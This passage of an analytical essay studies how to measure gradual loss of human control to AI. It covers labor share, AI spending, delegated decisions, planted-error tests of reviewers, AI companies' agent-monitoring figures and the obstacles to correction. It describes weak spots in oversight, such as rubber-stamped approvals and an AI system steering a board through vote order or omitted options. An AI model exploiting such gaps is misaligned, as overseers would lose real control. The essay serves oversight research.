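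Mehdi asked how anyone could attribute a change to AI if the change was happening across the whole economy. In some places, the comparison group of firms that don't use AI is already shrinking. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, though mainly in support functions. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones, but firms choose how much AI to use. If struggling firms use more AI to cut costs, they will lose more staff than other firms whether or not the AI replaces anyone.

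DG Trésor says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms have adopted so little of it. Researchers need adoption to be wide enough for its effects to be visible, but not so wide that nobody is left for comparison. If adoption is fast, the time between those two points could be shorter than the four years researchers have already spent disagreeing about AI's effect on young workers.

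Comparing countries that use AI with countries that don't would not help for long. A country that kept AI out would still buy AI-made goods and compete with foreign firms that use it. It would probably also differ in politics, wealth and trade, any of which could explain why its people fared better or worse.

A government could create a comparison group. For example, it could introduce an AI system for job centres in half its districts, chosen by lottery, two years before the rest. That would give good evidence about that system, but much less about harms that cross district boundaries, such as weaker consumer demand or a parliament's dependence on AI advice.

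### A faulty system, an owner's choice or competition

People may not know what to change even after researchers show convincingly that AI caused some harm. Suppose some home-care agencies adopt AI scheduling software. Visits to elderly patients shrink from 30 minutes to 20, and more patients end up in hospital. Hospital admissions don't rise at agencies without the software, so researchers conclude that the software is responsible.

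If the software misjudges how long patients need, the agencies can repair or replace it. If it works correctly but the owners told it to fit in more visits, they would give a replacement the same instruction, so the remedy is to inspect and penalise the owners. If every owner would prefer longer visits but the local council gives its contracts to the cheapest bidder, penalising one agency would only send its patients to another, so the council has to set a minimum length for all visits. The hospital figures could be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the software's logs, the owners' instructions and the terms of the contracts.

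Agency failure accounts for only part of this harm. If employers stop hiring junior staff because AI does junior work well, the AI is doing what they want, and making it more obedient would not bring the jobs back. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where competition makes firms automate too much, the effective remedy is a tax on automation. A government that mistook this kind of harm for a technical fault might spend years trying to fix software that already worked as intended.

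### Acting before the cause is settled

Governments sometimes respond before anyone has proved that AI caused a harm. The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* describes a case from 2026, when employment among 15- to 24-year-olds had been flat for two years and had shrunk in the past year, while employment across the economy grew by an average of 2.2%. The Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, which advises the government, thought AI was probably behind some of this but found it "too early to be definitive". It also pointed to slowdowns in sectors that had expanded quickly after the pandemic. The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, nevertheless called for continued investment in education and training.

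So some responses can begin before anyone has established whether AI caused the harm. But training is an easy measure to support early, because it may help young people whether their trouble comes from AI, interest rates or the end of a boom, and it doesn't require any firm to stop using AI. Burke was at the same time praising how quickly Ireland had adopted AI. A rule that returned work from AI systems to people would cost the firms using those systems money, and the firms could reasonably ask for proof that AI was the cause before they paid.

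## What labor share can and cannot reveal

Proof that AI has harmed people may come late or never, so a government might instead look for signs that influence is shifting while people are still comfortable. Labor share is the obvious measure to track. In the earlier example where output grew by 10% a year, consumption figures would have looked fine throughout, but people's share of output would have fallen from the first year.

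Pay matters here because most people depend on it for resources. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that the richest 1% of US households hold about a third of the nation's wealth and the bottom half holds 2%. People in that bottom half have little to live on or bargain with except their work. Nurses can close hospital wards by striking, and a government that taxes mainly wages has a reason to keep people employed. If firms could produce nearly everything without employees, both kinds of leverage would weaken, even if everyone received generous transfer payments.

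### How the figure is made

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides what workers earn by what businesses produce, both in current dollars:

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\text{employee compensation} + \text{estimated labor income of the self-employed}}{\text{output}}$$

Employee compensation covers wages and benefits. Labor income is harder to measure for the self-employed, because a self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools. BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as the average employee (Giandrea and Sprague 2017, *Estimating the US labor share*).

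Suppose businesses produce output worth $1,000 million. Their employees work 10 million hours for $500 million, or $50 an hour. Self-employed people work another 1 million hours, and BLS credits them with the same hourly rate, or $50 million in total, regardless of what they actually earned. The labor share is 550 divided by 1,000, or 55%.

The headline labor share series covers only the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit organisations and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Journalists often miss these exclusions. Popular Information, for example, called the figure labor's share of GDP.

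BLS publishes its first estimate of labor share about five weeks after a quarter ends and usually revises it about a month later. Revisions to the national accounts can also change several years of figures at once, as they did in November 2026. The last column below gives levels calculated from BLS's revised index.

| Quarter | First estimate | A month later | After the November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
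| January–March 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| July–September 2026 | 53.0% | due 8 December | 53.0% |

The 54.1% comes from Indeed Hiring Lab and the 53.7% from Quartz (2026). For the second quarter, BLS reported 52.9% in August and 52.8% in September, each time as a record low. In November, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 53.0% for the third quarter, also as a record low. Labor share fell by about 0.4 points between the two quarters in the revised series, but someone comparing the headlines would conclude that it had risen slightly. Barr was still citing 52.8% a week after the revision.

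Revisions can even reverse the direction of a change. In March 2026, BLS's index showed labor share falling slightly between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, but by November the revised index showed a rise over the same period. A movement of a few tenths of a point in one quarter is therefore poor evidence of a real change.

### The fall since 2000

In BLS figures published in 2017, labor share was 65.8% at the start of 1947 and 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. It then fell to 56.0% by the end of 2011 and recovered a little. It was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, and 53.0% a year later.

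Starting from early 2000 makes the decline in labor share look larger, because the share had been only 61.8% one quarter earlier. S&P Global (2026) puts the average for the 1990s at 61.7%. Measured from that average, the fall to date is nearly 9 points instead of 11.

Whichever starting point is used, well over half of the fall in labor share came before capable AI. The current index implies an average of about 56.5% in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. An alarm set to go off when labor share fell 5 points below its 1990s average would have sounded by the end of 2011, when AI posed little risk of escaping human control.

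Economists have several explanations for the earlier decline. Giandrea and Sprague describe research on more than 50 countries that attributes about half of it to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more machines and fewer workers. Other research points to American firms buying labor-intensive parts from abroad. The economist Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the 50-country study, disagrees with the many politicians who blame the market power of large companies. In *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, he points out that labor share fell in Germany and Japan as well as China and India, and generally fell most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest.

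If Neiman is right, the long decline in labor share reflected automation. But it didn't mean that people were losing control, because managers still controlled the machines that replaced workers.

### Declines on paper

Some of the fall in labor share may come from how people and firms report their income. In the economy with a labor share of 55%, suppose a group of doctors earns $40 million in salaries for 200,000 hours of work a year. They then become self-employed partners and take the same $40 million as business income. The remaining employees earn $460 million for 9.8 million hours, or about $47 an hour, and BLS now values all 1.2 million self-employed hours at that rate. Measured labor income drops to $516 million and labor share to 51.6%, although everyone earns the same as before.

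Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites an estimate that about a third of the decline comes from owners' pay turning into profit in this way, mostly in professional services, finance and health care. AI could add to the distortion. If a programmer leaves her employer and uses AI agents to run a one-woman company that makes $400 an hour, BLS will treat most of her income as a return on capital, even though she makes all the decisions.

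Gross labor share can also fall because equipment wears out faster. BLS uses gross output, which includes what firms spend on replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose output is 1,000, pay is 550 and depreciation is 150. If firms then invest in AI chips that wear out quickly, raising both output and depreciation by 50, gross labor share falls from 55% to 52.4%. Labor's share of output after depreciation stays at 64.7%, and owners are no richer. The gross figure may still be better for judging influence, because more of the economy's effort is going into replacing machines.

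DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, make the fullest case against the BLS series. Writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, they use the whole economy and remove depreciation and taxes. The choice of measure makes a large difference for the same quarter:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Share going to labor |
|---|---|
| Nonfarm business output (BLS, revised) | about 53.4% |
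| Gross domestic income, employees only | 50.4% |
| Net private income, employees only | 68.3% |

Labor's net share of income rose from about 69% in the late 1940s to about 75% in the 1970s, and DiSalvo and York say it has since returned to about where it started. They also note that a tariff automatically lowers the gross share, because tariff revenue counts as income that doesn't go to workers.

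This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "record low" but a weaker one to dismiss the recent decline, because on their own figures capital's share of net income rose from 17% in 2000 to 22.6% in 2026. Barr likewise accepted that some of the fall in labor share comes from how it is measured, but said a clear downward trend remains after adjusting for this.

### AI's part in the latest fall

Labor share also moves with the business cycle. It has typically dropped by about 1.3 points in the three quarters after a recession ends, because output recovers before pay does. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, June 2026), by New York Fed economists, argues that the decline since the pandemic looks much like those after recessions before 2000. It also finds that the decline happened within industries, not because activity moved towards industries with lower labor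 shares. The economists did not test for AI, and labor share has fallen by about another point since the latest quarter available to them.

In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, Boston Fed economists Garga and Olivei (2026) find that technological change played some role in the decline across industries and that the evidence for a separate rise in market power is more limited. But technology can itself give firms market power, and it includes much more than AI. DiSalvo and York note that capital's share jumped most in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools.

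Opinions differ on what caused the past year's changes. Neiman considers technological change a leading possible cause. Raymond Robertson, a labor economist whom Rogelberg interviewed, blames automation, while Morgan Stanley's economists said the cause of the productivity surge was still unclear but suggested it was cyclical. Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that most of its returns might go to capital in the future. AI may also have had an effect through investment. The Indeed Hiring Lab reports that growth in total factor productivity, which measures output beyond what extra labor and capital would explain, slowed from 1.5% to 0.8% in 2025. It concludes that spending on AI was raising output per worker but AI was not yet making firms more efficient.

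A simple breakdown helps to narrow the possibilities. Labor share equals hourly pay divided by the dollar value of output per hour, so

$$\text{growth in labor share} \approx \text{growth in hourly pay} - \text{growth in output per hour} - \text{growth in output prices}$$

In BLS's first estimates for the second quarter of 2026, pay grew at an annual rate of 2.7%, output per hour at 1.4% and the prices of what businesses produced at 7.0%. Labor share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 5.7%, or 0.8 points in the quarter. Pay outpaced productivity, so the fall came from prices. AI might have helped keep pay from catching up with prices, but a burst of inflation is the simpler explanation. In the third quarter, productivity grew faster than pay, 3.6% against 2.9%, which is closer to what automation would produce, but an ordinary economic upswing could produce the same pattern.

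AI probably explains little of the fall so far, though its contribution may be growing. A fast transition would be much easier to recognise. If labor share shrank by 7% a year, like the human share in the earlier example, it would fall by almost 4 percentage points in the first year, several times the size of a normal revision. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, labor share shrank by 1.6%. It would take about 47 years to reach 25% at that rate, compared with about ten years at 7%.

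Workers' real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the same year while labor share fell, which can happen when output grows fast enough. Labor share is most useful in such cases, because anyone watching only pay would see no problem.

### The same labor share with different influence

Labor share measures who gets paid, which is only loosely connected with who decides. The three invented economies below each produce 100.

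| | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to workers | 55 | 55 | 20 |
| Wages that people decide how to spend | 50 | 25 | 18 |
| Other output whose use people decide | 40 | 5 | 70 |
| Total that people direct | 90 | 30 | 88 |

In economy A, people run the companies and choose most of what they buy. In economy B, people earn good money from physical work that machines can't do, as in Bara's most favourable case, but AI systems decide what the companies build, and households let AI assistants choose more than half of what they buy. Labor share is 55% in both economies, and it could stay at 55% throughout a transition from A to B.

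Economy C has replaced most workers, but its citizens own the companies through a public fund, and elected trustees decide how to invest the profits. Labor share would make C look like the worst of the three, although people direct nearly as much of its output as they do in A.

So human ownership can replace wages as a source of influence, but only if owners can still direct what they own. If the trustees approved whatever their AI adviser recommended and could no longer judge the alternatives, they would be like the misled investors in Christiano's scenario, and C would be close to B. C would still score 88 if ten families owned everything, because the influence share counts humans as a group. Labor share would at least reflect most people's loss of income.

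The error in B is more dangerous than the false alarm in C. The false alarm might lead to a few years of unnecessary debate, but in B a government that trusted labor share would have no reason to start debating.

### Counting AI's share and AI's spending

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes two additions that address part of this problem. One is to measure AI's share of GDP as its own category. At present, income from an AI system that replaced a claims department goes into the same non-labor total as warehouse rent. If labor share fell from 55% to 45%, a separate category could show whether the 10 points had gone to AI or to landlords.

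It is hard to decide what counts as AI's contribution. Suppose a law firm bills clients $100,000 for work that an AI system mostly did, and pays the AI company $10,000. If statisticians count the AI company's revenue, AI's share is 10%. If they count the value of the tasks AI performed, it might be 80%. The revenue measure can also fall as reliance on AI grows. If the firm gives AI ten times as many tasks and competition cuts the price per task by 95%, its spending on AI halves.

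No statistical agency appears to publish such a share yet. The nearest substitute is investment in software, which BLS treats as a proxy for AI adoption, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. That investment grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, but it includes ordinary payroll and accounting programs. It also measures only spending, so it doesn't show which decisions firms leave to the software.

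The other proposal is to track unsupervised AI spending, which is money that AI systems spend without a person approving the purchase. This comes much closer to measuring the influence share. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent buys $2 million of timber a year and a manager approves $500,000 of it, the unsupervised part is $1.5 million. In economy B, unsupervised spending would be very large, and it would have grown year by year while labor share stayed the same.

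Nobody seems to publish this figure either, and it can't be calculated from existing accounts. The furniture maker's books record how much timber it bought and from whom, but not whether a person or an AI system chose the seller. Banks could ask firms to label payments that an AI agent starts. They would need a definition that excludes standing orders and index funds, which have moved money automatically for decades under rules that people wrote. They would also depend on firms noticing what their agents spend, and OpenAI took months to notice in the case of the cryptocurrency wallet.

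Even complete spending records would miss decisions that move no money, such as when an AI system turns down a loan application or leaves an option out of a minister's briefing.

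## Counting delegated decisions and human review

Counting delegated decisions is one way to measure how much people still decide. A delegated decision is a consequential choice that an AI system makes, or effectively settles by choosing the options people are given. Like labor share, the count could give a warning while incomes are still rising. But people can sign off on every decision and still influence hardly any of them, so the count's usefulness depends heavily on what it includes.

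### Five things to count

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend which small firms should get loans. The bank could track:

- the fraction of applications that the system mainly decides
- the human-in-the-loop rate, which is the fraction of AI actions or decisions that a person reviews or must approve
- how often loan officers override the system
- how long they spend on each review
- the scope of the system's authority, such as the largest loan it handles and whether it also sets interest rates

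The first is the hardest to measure. If an officer reads the recommendation, agrees and signs, the bank's records name the officer as the person who decided. The bank could learn more by having officers write down their own view of some applications before they see the recommendation.

In his RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests watching the trends in overrides, decision time and scope. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures for research at AI companies, including how far staff rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

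The human-in-the-loop rate depends heavily on the unit being counted. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to rebuild a website, approves its plan, and lets it run 199 commands unchecked. The rate is 1 in 200 if we count actions, but 100% if we count projects. The rate also depends on volume. If a team keeps reviewing 1,000 AI decisions a day while the daily total grows from 2,000 to 100,000, the rate drops from 50% to 1%.

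### What AI companies have measured

Some of the best public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending an email) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Claude itself classified the actions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

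About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. It was nearly always right when it found none. On the other hand, some customers may check an agent's work later, in ways Anthropic can't see.

People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on highly complex ones. The overall rate could therefore fall just because people give agents harder work, even if nobody becomes less careful with any particular kind of task.

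Changes in supervision are easier to see in Claude Code. In the table, a turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users let every action through automatically | about 20% among newer users | over 40% among users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% among users with about 10 sessions | about 9% among experienced users |
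| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |
| Turn length that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds | under 25 minutes in October 2025 | over 45 minutes in January 2026 |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Not every interruption is supervision. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived, and the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout.

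In September 2026 Anthropic published newer figures about its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

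About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened. It made more than a billion decisions in August and blocked one action in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Staff also supervise the agents they start, so people look at more than these 50 cases. But they could not have checked every decision, because at ten seconds each, a billion decisions would keep more than 17,000 people busy full time for a month.

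OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar results. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That is weak reassurance, because an agent can recommend dropping one project in ten words and then write 10,000 lines of code for another.

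Delegation is growing fast inside these two companies, but the figures are much weaker evidence of how fast it is growing elsewhere. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and programmers can test an agent's work by running it. Nobody seems to publish comparable figures for courts, hospitals or ministries.

### Counting who could win a vote

Many of the most important decisions belong to groups, such as boards, committees and parliaments. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, analyze these decisions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whenever they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how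 decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

A board that decides by simple majority shows how this works. With five human members, any three can win, so the number of minimal winning coalitions is

$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

and all ten consist of humans. If the board adds two AI members, it takes four votes out of seven to win. There are now $\binom{7}{4} = 35$ minimal winning coalitions, and only $\binom{5}{4} = 5$ of them are all human. If AI systems then replace two of the humans, no all-human coalition can win.

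| | 5 humans | 5 humans, 2 AIs | 3 humans, 4 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to win | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimal winning coalitions | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| All human | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 30 | 34 |
| All AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After just the first change, three humans can no longer carry a motion by themselves. They need a fourth human or one of the two AI members. If the AI members always vote together, any two humans can win by siding with them.

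These counts change as soon as the board's membership does, even if every decision the board makes is excellent and everyone affected gets richer. This is an advantage over measures that change only after harm occurs. But the counts can overstate human influence. On the last board, 34 of the 35 minimal winning coalitions include at least one human. If the four AI members are copies of the same model, though, they will probably vote alike nearly every time, and whenever they do, the three humans cannot affect the result.

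Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose agency:

- Human disenfranchisement reduces the number of people who take part in a decision.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a part in it.
- AI agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Adding two AI members to the board is enfranchisement. Replacing two humans with AI systems combines the first two routes.

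The model also has an end state, in which only one minimal coalition remains and it is decisive for every choice. Everyone outside that group could agree and still not outvote it. The group need not consist of AI systems, since a junta of three generals would also fit the definition. Moon and Boudreaux offer the end state as a reference point for measuring how far people are from irreversible loss, but it may not coincide with the point of no return. People might still be able to switch off the power after losing every vote, or they might have nobody left to carry out their decisions even though they could win every vote.

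The larger practical problem is that few formal bodies, if any, give AI systems a vote today. Even if a board follows its AI adviser's recommendation every time, all ten of its winning coalitions still consist only of humans.

### Control of the agenda

The coalition counts do not measure agenda control at all. Suppose a hospital's five human board members have money for either a clinic, more nurses or a scanner. Two members prefer the clinic, then nurses, then the scanner. Two prefer nurses, then the scanner, then the clinic. The fifth prefers the scanner, then the clinic, then nurses. In votes between two options, the clinic beats nurses by 3 to 2, nurses beat the scanner by 4 to 1, and the scanner beats the clinic by 3 to 2.

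An AI system prepares the meeting. It decides which two options the board compares first, and the winner then faces the third.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses or scanner | Nurses | Nurses or clinic | Clinic |
| Clinic or scanner | Scanner | Scanner or nurses | Nurses |
| Clinic or nurses | Clinic | Clinic or scanner | Scanner |

The system can produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes, without casting one itself. This remains true if the members anticipate it and vote tactically in the first round, although each order then leads to a different winner than before. Humans cast every vote, so the human-in-the-loop rate is 100%, and there is no recommendation for anyone to override.

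Leaving an option out is simpler still. If all five members would have preferred to repair the old ward but the briefing doesn't mention that option, they will choose something else and may be content with it. Boudreaux calls this influence practically invisible, because people don't know about the options they never saw.

To check whether an AI system is narrowing the board's choice, an organisation could have staff draw up options without AI for a random sample of decisions, say 20 a year, and show the board both the staff's list and the AI system's. If members often prefer an option that only the staff had listed, the system is narrowing their choice. This takes staff time, and it works only while the organisation still employs people who can produce a decent list. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept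 whatever it gives him. He and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### Whether heavy use means lost influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many people will be pleased that it does so much valuable work for them. Boudreaux, whose work concerns the loss of human agency, says his own agency has grown in many ways because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could.

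Suppose a rural clinic starts using AI to read X-rays that it used to send to a city hospital, so its nurse can now decide on the spot whom to refer. An insurer's doctors start accepting all of its AI system's assessments of claims. Each organisation goes from zero to 5,000 AI judgements a year, so an adoption count is the same for both. But the nurse can now do more of what she wants for her patients, while the insurer's doctors no longer decide claims themselves.

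This objection seems right, and it means that a rise in AI use does not by itself show a fall in the influence share. Sorting uses by type helps only a little. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that just over half of conversations in its Claude app were collaborative, meaning that users were learning, revising a task or getting feedback. Automated use dominated among businesses that connect their software to Claude. But someone who talks with Claude for an hour about whether to leave her husband may hand over more judgement than a firm that automates 10,000 invoices.

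The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job, and asking whether people can predict important features of what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind is empowered, while one who types prompts and picks the best result is closer to a curator. Having a powerful tool isn't enough, since a person with a remote control for the whole universe isn't particularly empowered if they have no idea what the buttons do.

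Researchers could also ask people how much control they feel they have. Self-reports are easy to collect, but they may be unreliable. In the earlier evidence from Sharma and colleagues, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had taken on false beliefs.

The post's most useful suggestion is to test human overseers by sending them cases they should flag and checking whether they do. This would reveal rubber-stamping, which means approving AI decisions without a review that would catch errors.

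### Reviews that catch little

Suppose people at a benefits office review all 1,000 decisions that its AI system makes in a month. Managers secretly plant 40 clearly faulty decisions among these, and the reviewers catch 10 of the 40.

$$\text{human-in-the-loop rate} = \frac{1000}{1000} = 100\% \qquad \text{catch rate} = \frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

If 2% of the other 960 decisions are wrong, and the reviewers catch the same share of these, they sign off on about 14 genuine errors each month.

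Managers should also check how often the reviewers reject sound decisions. A reviewer who rejected a quarter of all decisions at random would also catch about 10 of the 40 planted errors, while rejecting some 240 sound decisions. The measured catch rate is also imprecise because it rests on only 40 planted errors. With 10 caught, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%.

A low override rate is almost impossible to interpret without planted errors. If the AI system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its decisions, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

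Anthropic ran a test of this kind on approval prompts, the messages in which Claude Code asks for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, which could mean that most commands are harmless. So the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

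The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing these prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. But its data on real use suggest that many programmers don't value the prompts much either, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

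The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. Still, people seem to think harder about a few large choices than about many small ones. A company that asked its staff to approve three plans a day might leave them with more influence than one that asked them to approve 300 commands, even though its human-in-the-loop rate would be far lower.

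In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This must have sharply cut the human-in-the-loop rate for commands. If people were catching only about one dangerous command in seven, the rate fell much more than actual human checking did. But the change also moved the decision about what counts as dangerous from the user to a system that Anthropic designs.

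In code review, the human-in-the-loop rate can stay level while reviewers look less closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. For changes without detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For changes made with AI, comments per line fell to 36% of that rate.

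Reviewers may be putting in about the same effort as before, spread over much more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. With nearly three times as much code and slightly less than half as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be about 30% higher. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes. Some of the fall in comments per line could also be harmless, if AI writes tidier code that needs fewer remarks.

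Human review is weaker for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, often with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point since then, although the decline is smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, gives the people responsible short notice, and has them explain it for up to about ninety minutes without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it. A few audits would be enough to expose a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, the chance that 17 random audits find at least one failure is

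$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 99\%$$

If only 5% would fail, reaching the same confidence takes 90 audits. No company has tried this yet, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade or how well staff could bluff.

Tests of reviewers also miss institutions that fail to act on what their reviewers find, as a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, because they concentrate on errors that are easy to plant. An officer at the benefits office might flag a faulty decision within a minute, and the office might then take eight months to reverse it because its lawyers fear admitting liability. This would still count as a success in the catch rate. Managers could learn more by recording the time from flag to correction.

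### Which measures would change first

Suppose the bank from the first example keeps all of these records for five years.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loan the system handles | $50,000 | $250,000 | $2 million |
| Human-in-the-loop rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minutes per review | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Overrides | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| Loans that borrowers fail to repay | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

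The bank's results improve throughout, so anyone waiting for harm sees nothing wrong. The human-in-the-loop rate stays the same. Overrides fall, but they would also fall if the system were improving. Review time has more than halved by year 3, which might only reflect a better screen layout. But the officers also catch only 60% of planted errors, down from 80%, and better software doesn't explain that. With 40 planted cases a year, the drop would be just large enough to stand out from chance. Over the same period, the system's authority has grown fivefold.

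Scope and review time would probably give the earliest signal, because they change when managers reorganise the work, before anyone has made a bad decision. Both produce false alarms. The catch rate is harder to measure but can show whether the alarm is real. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that such metrics work best together, because none tracks the underlying change perfectly. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

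To check for influence that errors don't reveal, the bank could also have officers decide 100 applications each quarter without seeing the system's recommendation. Suppose they disagree with the system on 12 of these, but override it in only 1 case out of 100 when they can see its recommendation. Then the recommendation determines the decision in roughly 11 cases out of 100. If the system judges credit risk better than the officers do, the bank and its customers may be better off. But the officers have still stopped deciding those cases, and neither the catch rate nor the repayment figures would show that.

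Nobody has all of this information. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out that only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. They know how many actions their agents take and how often users click "approve". But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a business customer's software into one session, so it often can't tell what larger decision an action belongs to. The bank knows who signed each loan, how long the officer had the file open and what the system may do without approval. It has no obvious reason to publish any of this, or to plant errors that might embarrass it.

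Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for AI companies, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and that independent researchers develop surveys and time-tracking software. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures from inside the company. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level of any of these measures it would limit automation, and neither tracks whether its staff understand what the agents produce.

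Those plans cover the companies that build AI, but a bank regulator could also ask lenders for review times and results from planted-error tests, much as it already asks for data on their bad loans. Ministries would be harder to monitor, because an AI provider can't easily tell which of its billions of tool calls shaped a minister's briefing, and a ministry that files only the final briefing has no record of the options the AI left out.

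## Whether correction could come before control is lost

Suppose a bank regulator collects the results of planted-error tests and finds that loan officers at most banks approve nearly everything their AI systems recommend. The regulator now has a warning and knows the cause, but people are still not making the decisions, and the correction lag, $L_C$, has only just begun.

How long correction takes depends on what the regulator wants to correct. A bank could replace a faulty lending system with a better one in a few months. Returning loan decisions to people at every bank would mean hiring and training thousands of officers and accepting higher costs, which could take many years. So a society might be very good at fixing individual AI systems and still be unable to take back the decisions it has delegated to AI.

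### What could block a correction

Competition makes it expensive to go first. The insurer in the earlier example would lose $17 million a year by dropping its claims system, or $17 for each of its million customers. Few people would care if every insurer charged the extra $17, but if only one did, some of its customers would leave for cheaper rivals. A national law could bind all of a country's insurers, but no government can bind the states it competes with. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies that insist on strict human oversight will become uncompetitive, and that states will face the same pressure in defence, economic planning and diplomacy.

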